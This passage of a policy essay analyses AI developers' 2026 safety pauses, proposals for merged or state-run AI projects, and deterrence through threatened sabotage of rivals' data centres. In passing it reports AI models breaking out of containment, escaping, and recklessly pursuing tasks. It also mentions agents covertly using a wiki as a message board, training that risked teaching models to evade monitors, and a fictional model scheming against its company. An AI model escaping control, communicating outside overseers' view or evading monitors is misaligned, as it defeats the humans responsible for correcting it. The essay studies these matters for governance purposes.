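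Amodei made the same case on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Of these, Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both companies, wrote "Dario is right".

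According to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay supports the idea that a company can restrain itself, but it is hard to assess because neither its length nor the evidence behind it is public.

The American government refused to slow AI development. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". President Trump said later that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that it was leading China "by a lot". His administration has asked companies only for a voluntary accord. Bessent's argument closely matches the one made by the less worried researchers in *AI 2027*. Trump's claim of a large lead undercuts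 that argument, since a country that is far ahead has more time to spare.

By late November, the companies were asking for legislation. Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, including mandatory audits and a regulator with the power to ban the release of a dangerous model, because he thought voluntary measures could not bind everyone. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had already warned that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

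### The pauses beside the scenarios' decisions

| Case | Evidence | Delay | Cost against rivals | Who pressed for it | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, racing ending | Ambiguous signs of a hidden goal | None | None | Safety team, then the public | Light retraining; the signs vanished |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same signs, then proof | About three months | The whole lead, until the government stepped in | The public, and the committee's own fear | Replaced the model |
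| OpenAI, July–August | Proven break-ins | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Not published; Astra came out on 3 September | Public exposure | Containment, monitoring and training |
| OpenAI, September | Another escape and earlier incidents | 11 days | Not published | OpenAI, under public criticism | Mainly containment |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Model shelved; GPT-6.2 out on 17 November | A few weeks at most, if GPT-6.2 replaced it | OpenAI | Not known |
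| Anthropic, summer | Proven break-ins | Several weeks for riskier training | Not published | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Containment and training; one root cause not found |
| Meta, Muse | Not published | Not published | Not published | Meta | Not known |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | At least six weeks of pre-training | Potentially the largest | Anthropic | Work continues |

The real cases differ from the fictional one mainly in the kind of evidence. OpenBrain's committee has hints that Agent-4 is plotting against the company, but no visible harm. In the summer of 2026, the harm was beyond dispute, but the companies' investigations pointed to models recklessly pursuing a task. Visible harm makes a pause much easier to defend to colleagues and investors. None of the published cases shows what a developer would do about a useful model that had harmed nobody but might be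 scheming.

OpenAI also sacrificed less with these decisions than OpenBrain would have. It locked away the research model behind the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, stayed in service, and Astra was nearly ready. OpenBrain has no equal substitute for Agent-4. OpenAI's two broad pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That is close to the month that Kokotajlo's audience expected a leading company to give up, though this may be a coincidence.

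Both companies' repairs went further than OpenBrain's light retraining. They changed how they reward models, and Anthropic adapted its new monitoring for use during training so that a model would not learn to evade it. But fixing the defects they had found did not show that no others remained. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

### Two explanations for the short pauses

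On one reading, developers stop when the evidence is strong and public. OpenAI continued its tests after private warnings in May and June, then paused in August once the attack on Hugging Face was known. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed the company, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Fear of rivals did not prevent the pause, even though Anthropic was saying publicly that it did not need one.

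If this reading is right, the weakness in the fourth link is secrecy, and rules that force disclosure would achieve much of what a slowdown would. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. But Anthropic's three-day rollback and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that developers sometimes respond to private evidence, so the reading may be too pessimistic about what they do in private.

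The other reading is that short, partial pauses are what we should expect from companies in a race. Each company decided for itself when to restart, new models kept coming out, and the larger sacrifices depended on others acting too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released its most powerful model three days earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

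Calls for coordination can fit this reading and still be sincere. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call Trust, in which each side will pause only if the other does. A company in that situation would take small precautions alone and ask for an enforceable agreement on the rest, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

Ordinary commercial interest could also explain much of this behaviour. A company with no rivals would still want to sell Astra and to restart expensive computers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. The money may have made the delay easier to afford, and a reputation for caution may also appeal to investors.

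The record counts against the claim that competition stops developers from pausing at all. It fits better with a weaker claim, that developers carry on while the evidence is scattered or ambiguous and return to work soon after a public failure. Competition could explain why the pauses were so short, but companies have published little about how they chose their restart dates. Anthropic's next decision may be more informative, because OpenAI's newest models are already on sale. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if security work has not progressed enough by January.

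## Government-run and merged AI projects

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that would bind every American developer. A government that wanted to end the race between companies could also merge their AI projects or take one over. Several scenarios include this step but differ on how it affects safety. A single project can be careful because no domestic rival will overtake it. But it also gives a small group control of the most powerful models, and that group may include the officials who worry most about China.

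### Which race a merger ends

A merger lengthens the leader's lead only if it includes the nearest rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead over that rival divided by the enmity between them. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1, its closest American competitor has 0.9, the best Chinese developer has 0.4, and enmity is 0.8. The leader then chooses a safety level of about 0.13. If the two American companies merge, their lead over the nearest rival is 0.6 and the safety level rises to 0.75. But if the American competitor has 0.5 and the Chinese developer 0.8, the lead is 0.2 with or without a merger, so the safety level doesn't change.

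The three-company story by the AI Futures Project resembles the first case, since OpenBrain's American competitors are a month behind it and China is more than six months behind. *AI 2027* resembles the second, because OpenBrain's American competitors are about six months behind it in July 2027, while DeepCent is two months behind in August.

Even in the second case, a merger can help by pooling computing power. In *AI 2027*, the White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It would take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for DeepCent. The law would not determine whether OpenBrain used the extra chips for safety work or to go faster.

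China's leaders might see a merger as the start of a national effort to defeat them, and their reaction could cancel part of the gain. If enmity rose to 1 in the first example and China halved the gap to 0.3, the safety level would be 0.3. That is still better than 0.13, but most of the improvement is gone.

A single project may also be more secure, because it has fewer buildings, networks and employees to protect. In *AI 2027*, for example, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2. The attacks do little serious damage to China's merged project, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into a hardened zone at a nuclear power plant and cut it off from outside networks. But a thief who breaks into the only project can steal everything, and a rival that cannot steal from it may decide to sabotage it.

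### Clearances, committees and confiscated chips

In *AI 2027*, the American government takes control in small steps. In February 2027, a staffer gives the president a list of options that ends with full nationalization. His advisers, who lead technology companies, tell him nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract.

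By May, the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some AI safety sympathisers, who it fears might leak. Losing them barely slows research, since AI systems do most of it, but could matter much more for alignment, where OpenBrain has only about ten people with the right experience and access. The clearance process also fails to catch Beijing's last spy.

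A leaked memo from OpenBrain's safety-minded staff is one reason the White House sets up the Oversight Committee. If the clearances had removed everyone willing to leak, the suspicions might never have left the company, and the committee might never have voted. Outside checks are also weak. Britain's AI Security Institute has no access, because OpenBrain promised it access before "deployment" and defines that word as release to the public.

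The committee brings in people who do not profit from selling the model, but their main worry is losing to China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't treat government involvement as a solution, since the same committee votes to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. In a fully nationalized project, staff would have less power to resist such a change, whether the new chief executive was more or less careful than the old one.

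The three-company story contains two mergers with different motives. NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs begin discussing a merger in the summer to compete better with OpenBrain, which is pulling ahead. They complete it in October, after the memo about Agent-4 leaks. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company, and Elaris's model, Elara-3, becomes its only flagship.

In November, American officials discover that China has overtaken them, and the president decides to concentrate the country's computing power. He has to choose whether to merge everyone into OpenBrain or Elaris. Tests have made Elara-3 look more and more trustworthy, while Agent-3, OpenBrain's remaining model, may be misaligned. He uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its total to alignment and control, up from 3% at OpenBrain.

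This is the most favourable picture of consolidation in the scenarios, and it depends on the order of events. The government can pick the better company because two companies have built comparable models that can test each other. If it had merged them in the spring, it would probably have chosen OpenBrain, which was ahead, and nobody would have had an equally capable model to examine Agent-4. The president also stops deliberating because he fears China, so the choice might have gone the other way if the tests had taken a few weeks longer. The story's author also assumed that Elara-3 was aligned, and if every company's model were misaligned, moving the chips between companies would achieve little.

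### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he does not expect soldiers to seize the laboratories. Under such an arrangement, the leading companies and cloud providers would join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

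His main reasons are security and legitimacy. He thinks that no start-up can protect superintelligence from Chinese intelligence agencies and that no private chief executive should command it. A government has a chain of command, courts, a legislature and long experience with dangerous weapons. A single project could also spend its lead on alignment without pressure from domestic competitors.

Courts and legislatures can restrain a project only if they know what it is doing. In *AI 2027*, a few dozen officials know the full abilities of Agent-2, and Congress finds out about Agent-4 from a newspaper. Aschenbrenner's legitimacy argument is therefore strongest for a project open to legislators and independent inspectors, but the security he also argues for would require keeping almost everyone out, so a government would have to give up some legitimacy or some security.

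### Arguments for and against one project

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would end competition among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, so its overall effect on racing is unclear. They are also unsure about security, since a central project could defend itself better but would attract more determined attacks. They come down against the idea because it would concentrate power. When there are several companies, each limits what the others can charge, hide or demand, and a government has to bargain with all of them, but a few people running a single project could control the country's most capable AI and refuse to share it.

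But they do not recommend spending much effort on preventing a single project. They think it is more useful to promote safeguards that would improve the outcome with either one project or many. For example, a government could protect whistleblowers or require outside audits in both cases.

A government can also end much of the race among companies without merging them, by imposing the binding rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for. Such rules would preserve several models and safety teams. Neither the rules nor a merger would address a foreign rival. Kokotajlo's group has moved in this direction. Its scenarios depict consolidation, but *AI 2040* recommends spreading power more widely.

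Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI consider a more ambitious version in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In their "US National Project" scenario, the United States races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. To succeed, it has to stay ahead, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, avoid war with the countries it would dominate, keep control of its own AI and prevent its leaders from abusing their power. Barnett and Scher regard this as far too dangerous and want governments to build the ability to halt AI development together. They are pessimistic largely because they think alignment is very hard. Someone who thinks two years of careful work would solve alignment could agree that these obstacles exist and still prefer a national project to an unregulated race.

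Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for a national race undermines itself. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. The system could also be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it, and whoever commanded it at home could ignore the institutions meant to restrain them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, much like the situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust.

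The conclusion holds only if governments fear those dangers as much as they want to win. A president who believes that his engineers can control the system and that China will not dare to attack would still prefer winning to mutual restraint. The argument may therefore be less persuasive to the officials who would launch the project than to people who already worry about losing control.

Full nationalization may not be the likely outcome. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) covers a single project under direct government control, which it treats as the extreme end of a range. Deric Cheng and Katzke describe the rest of that range in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expect the US government to control AI companies without owning them, through a growing set of tools such as defence contracts, security clearances, export controls, board seats and orders under the Defense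 Production Act. Most of what the government does in *AI 2027* fits this description.

Soft control may have the drawbacks of a merger without its main benefit. Clearances and classified contracts add secrecy and push out dissenters, but the companies keep racing each other as long as they remain separate. In the three-company story, the White House puts military and intelligence staff into all three companies, and each carries on because it fears losing to the other two.

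### What the Manhattan Project shows about safety

Supporters of a national AI project often cite the American effort to build the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. It was secret and centralized, and it began as a race against Germany, so it offers some evidence about how careful such a project can be.

Secrecy created a danger at the uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The workers did not know what the uranium was for, and the physicist Emilio Segrè, visiting from the Los Alamos laboratory, saw that they were handling it in ways that could start a chain reaction. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to help, recalled that the Army agreed to explain the danger only after he warned that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

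Manhattan Project scientists took other dangers seriously despite the race. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues did calculations that convinced them it would not. Like those scientists, OpenBrain's researchers in *AI 2027* share the risk with everyone else on Earth, but they have no equations that could settle whether their work will cause a catastrophe.

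People outside the project fared worse. The Army did not warn the people living downwind before it tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, the day before President Truman's conference with Stalin and Churchill opened at Potsdam. That month, seventy scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering Japan terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman apparently never saw it.

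The Manhattan Project continued even though American intelligence had concluded by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The government was still at war with Japan and had begun to think about the Soviet Union. A state project can outlast the rival that justified it, which weakens the hope that an American AI project would slow down once it was safely ahead of China.

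The Manhattan Project was less secure than its reputation suggests. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, whose first nuclear test, in 1949, used a close copy. Racing also poorly explains the best-known laboratory accidents, because Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin received fatal doses of radiation after Japan had surrendered. The project is a single case and did not merge competing companies, but it suggests that secrecy harms safety most when the people in danger are not told about the danger or cannot object.

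### Steps toward state control in 2026

According to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. Otherwise, it might label the company a "supply chain risk" or compel it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, refused in a public letter. The Pentagon applied the label in March, and Anthropic went to court.

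Like Aschenbrenner, the Pentagon holds that elected governments, not chief executives, should decide how a country uses such a weapon. But the dispute gives reason to doubt that the state would be the more cautious partner. Officials threatened to override a company's own restrictions with the same law that the president in the three-company story uses to give computing power to the safer company. Those restrictions concerned use, though, so the case is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a model that might be misaligned.

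The White House also gained influence over which models companies release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, because no law let the government block deployment. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Without published thresholds, a careful company cannot tell in advance what would satisfy officials, though a well-connected company may be able to release its model without knowing.

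Government assessments of AI models may also have become more secret. ValueTheMarkets' *Recent Changes to AI Model Oversight* claims that an executive order of 2 June moved these assessments to a classified system and ended public reports on them. The site writes for investors and is a weak source for government policy. If the claim is right, outside researchers lost access to findings from a centre that had completed more than 40 evaluations.

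On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The measures might help a worried employee reach someone independent. They do not limit how fast any company develops its next model, so the companies still have a reason to race.

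Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which "will not function as an AI research laboratory", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

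Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the government deal with the other risks. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view, but it lacks the promise to spend part of the lead on safety. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force coordinates prosecutions, aims to keep foreign states and criminals from misusing AI, and advises on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation".

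### Shares in AI companies

State ownership has advanced further in other industries than among AI developers. The libertarian Cato Institute counted federal stakes in 41 companies in Trump's second term (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting each leading AI company give 5% to a public fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). In an autumn interview, Trump said of taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

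A 5% holding would not let the government run a company, but it could give officials a profit motive, which is one of the motives that public control is supposed to remove. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee who owns part of a team. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, which cost $8.9 billion, was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. An official with the power to pause work at a partly state-owned company would know that doing so might cause the Treasury a similar loss.

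The White House can also influence a company without owning any of it. In November, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct and took him back less than two weeks later, reportedly under heavy pressure from the White House. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that Trump considered Huang essential to keeping America's lead over China, so the rivalry helped protect Huang from his own board. In *AI 2027*, officials want to replace OpenBrain's chief executive but back down when its employees protest.

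China has not announced anything like the DeepCent-led merger in *AI 2027*, and its AI developers were still competing in the autumn of 2026. But the state already has several tools of soft control. Companies have had to register public generative AI services with the authorities since 2023, and state-backed bodies own 1% "golden shares", which carry a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. Beijing has used these tools mainly to control what people can read and publish, but it could also use them to direct research, and American officials would find it hard to tell when that had begun. Chinese officials have a similar problem with the American Super Intelligence Force, which has no laboratory but is led by the country's intelligence chief.

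## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Katzke and Futerman expect a government to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, and they count this as a reason not to start one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the same danger could hold every country back, because a country has little reason to race for superintelligence if it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the response.

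### Why a state would attack

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their argument depends on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They think the first country to achieve this could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability, then develop weapons its rivals could not match and perhaps neutralise their nuclear forces. Rivals would have no reason to trust its promises to use this power peacefully. A recursion could also produce a superintelligence that nobody controls, which would threaten the country's allies as much as its enemies.

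A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could start with espionage to find out how far the project had got. It could then covertly spoil a training run, launch open cyberattacks, bomb data centres and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add tampering with the rival's model and destroying the factories that supply its chips. They think such threats may become normal whether or not anyone plans it.

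Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's leading projects easy to attack. Developers keep billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and most have weak security. Protecting everything would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on its models.

In Tan's model of a race, a country launches a dangerous AI because it expects its rival to launch one if it waits. Sabotage gives it a third option, which is to hold back and stop the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments that can sabotage each other's projects will eventually prefer inspections and agreed limits, and that the threat of sabotage will then help enforce them.

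Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the first step of the argument, that a country could not live with a rival's success. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that AI may keep advancing slowly enough for rivals to keep up, that China could steal a leading model, and that nuclear forces might survive even against superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can't base their security on the hope that research will never speed up dramatically. The possibility of a speedup is a fair reason to prepare for sabotage, but a government would need to be more confident that one was coming before carrying out sabotage.

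### Seeing the danger in time

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the state making it can see what the rival is doing, recognise when to act, set the project back far enough, convince the rival that it is serious, and prevent a wider war. Nuclear deterrence met the first two conditions fairly well, since radar and satellites can detect missiles and a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

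The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress on AI. Spies can count data centres, but the same data centre can train an ordinary model or a dangerous one. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer might hide data centres or spread its work over many of them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their reply addresses the objection that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would work, because a state that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out.

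*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can detect only after the inspections begin. The state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as an ordinary data centre, and the other government would probably regard that as blackmail.

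Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion itself as the red line that would justify sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney object that progress towards it comes in small steps, none of which looks worth fighting over. In *AI 2027*, for example, the speed-up that OpenBrain gets from its AI grows from threefold to about fiftyfold within the year. A government that would clearly attack at a fiftyfold speed-up would struggle to explain why it had not attacked at twenty-five, or why it should attack at three.

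Rivals also need enough time to respond after the red line is crossed. Abecassis fears that a recursion could reach superintelligence before a rival had noticed and responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years. Even if those projections are right, a government might spend much of that time working out whether the recursion had begun. Abecassis would move the line back to something visible, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. He accepts that this would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

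Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be useful without being exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Nobody knows the exact threshold, but nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. A nationwide blackout would be obvious to everyone, however, while experts could disagree for months about whether a company had automated its research.

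Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite conclusion from the same American threat, which is in the government's 2018 nuclear policy. If it deters a cyberattack on the power grid, it might also deter one on an American AI project. China would then have to judge whether the United States values its data centres as much as its electricity. The vagueness that Hendrycks and Khoja favour would work against the country trying to enforce the red line.

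### How much damage an attack would do

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch training closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they could restore a version from before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer's chips may be of different kinds and spread across several companies' data centres, and operators could cut the power when they noticed something wrong. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but an attacker might need to hit many sites.

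A delay is still valuable to someone who wants more time for safety work, and Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* favour the sabotage plan over racing. But MAIM is supposed to deter a rival from trying, rather than delay it.

Recent attacks on data centres provide some evidence about the damage sabotage could do. On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near one in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run cloud services on the largest scale. Amazon divides each region into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the strikes disabled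 two of the three zones in the UAE. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

The drone attack caused lasting damage. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's damaged sites in both countries were still offline. Two days later, Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

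The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon designed its fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders, not missiles, and quotes an IT professor who says such large buildings are hard to hide. A six-month outage is also longer than the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated between open models and the frontier. If a developer lost all its computing power for that long, a close rival could overtake it.

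But the attacks did not stop Amazon. AP described the disruption as localized and limited, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. An AI company with spare chips elsewhere could move a training run in the same way. The strikes are even weaker evidence about whether one great power would attack another's AI project. Iran was already at war, and its Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

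The attacks may also make later attacks harder. Hindustan Times reported talk of putting data centres underground. If developers could do this despite the heat, an attacker would need heavier weapons to do the same damage.

### When an attack seems worth the risk

A state that can damage its rival's project still has to decide whether to do it. In a simple model, it attacks if

q × d × L × s > C + w × W.

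On the left, q is the chance that the rival has crossed the red line, d is the chance that the rival would then dominate the world, L is the loss if it did, and s is the share of this danger that the attack would remove. On the right, C is the direct cost of attacking, w is the chance that the attack leads to war, and W is the loss from that war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100, W is 150, C is 2, d is 60% and w is 10%, and that an attack would remove the whole danger. The right side is then 17. A state that is 80% sure the rival has crossed the line expects a loss of 48 if it does nothing, so it attacks. A state that is only 20% sure expects a loss of 12, so it waits. The table shows how sure a state would need to be before attacking under other assumptions.

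| Share of the danger the attack removes | Chance of war | Certainty needed to attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 28% |
| Half | 10% | 57% |
| All | 20% | 53% |
| Half | 20% | Would not attack even if certain |

Doubt about the red line can cause two mistakes. A state that is 20% sure does nothing, although the rival may be making a bid for dominance. At 40%, the state in the first row attacks, although the rival has probably done nothing wrong. Inspections would reduce both mistakes by moving q closer to 0% or 100%, a good argument for the transparency Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend.

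In the model, the state's beliefs also matter as much as its weapons. A president who thinks superintelligence is science fiction would set d close to zero and never attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic disadvantage. They think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

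Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to change their minds as the danger becomes clearer, and they point out that spies and military hackers prepare for such attacks anyway. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is a poor guide to relations between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Whether the threat would stop a determined rival

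Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation raised a different problem in a 2025 commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country loses "essentially the same" whether it stops its own project or a rival destroys it. The country might therefore prefer to continue and take the chance that the sabotage fails.

A second inequality shows when they are right. If a is the chance that sabotage succeeds, G is the value of reaching superintelligence first and K is whatever a failed attempt costs beyond the project itself, a country prefers to try when

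(1 − a) × G > a × K.

If K is zero, a country does better by attempting the project unless sabotage is certain to succeed. With G at 100 and a 90% chance that sabotage succeeds, K has to be above 11 to deter the attempt. The extra loss, K, could come from damage to data centres that the country uses for ordinary AI, from sanctions or from wider military attacks. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably need threats against targets outside AI, which he considers much more dangerous than threats against the project alone. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed promoting MAIM, comes close to this when it says that a destabilising project must "provoke retaliation".

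Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if a country races anyway. They would direct it at the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, so a country that complied could keep its other AI work. It would therefore lose much less than Rehman and his colleagues assume. A country that tried to protect itself from sabotage would have to divert money from research. Other states could also infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate, and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

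By then, however, those steps might be very dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum generally favour deterrence, but in *Against racing to AGI* they warn that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask governments not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This is hard to combine with good security, because the measures that stop terrorists from stealing a model also stop foreign agencies from tampering with it.

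Wildeford and Delaney describe how a country could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any attack, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements on red lines. If both sides did this, they would still be racing, but neither could see the other's progress.

Sabotage threats could also affect how a developer deals with a model that may be misaligned. If a rival regards loss of control as a reason to attack, a government could provoke an attack by admitting to warning signs. Officials might then keep quiet about them, and the warning channel that the United States and China planned in 2026 would carry less useful information. But the threat could help those who want to shut the model down, since keeping it running would carry an immediate risk of attack as well as the more distant risk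 of losing control.

Two of the RAND critics have since helped to develop alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, so that the United States could withstand a rival reaching AGI without having to win the race or stop it. Resilience reduces L, the loss from a rival's success in the first inequality, and so reduces the reason to attack. It would help little against a rival's AI that nobody controlled, unless the country's defences also worked against that AI.

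### Why sabotage does not stop the race in AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains several kinds of sabotage, and its governments fear each other, but neither stops racing. China is behind, so it has the stronger reason to attack, but it steals Agent-2 instead. An anonymous commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft is a way to sabotage a project, because it reduces the leader's advantage. Unlike bombing, theft also gives the thief a better model, which makes the race closer.

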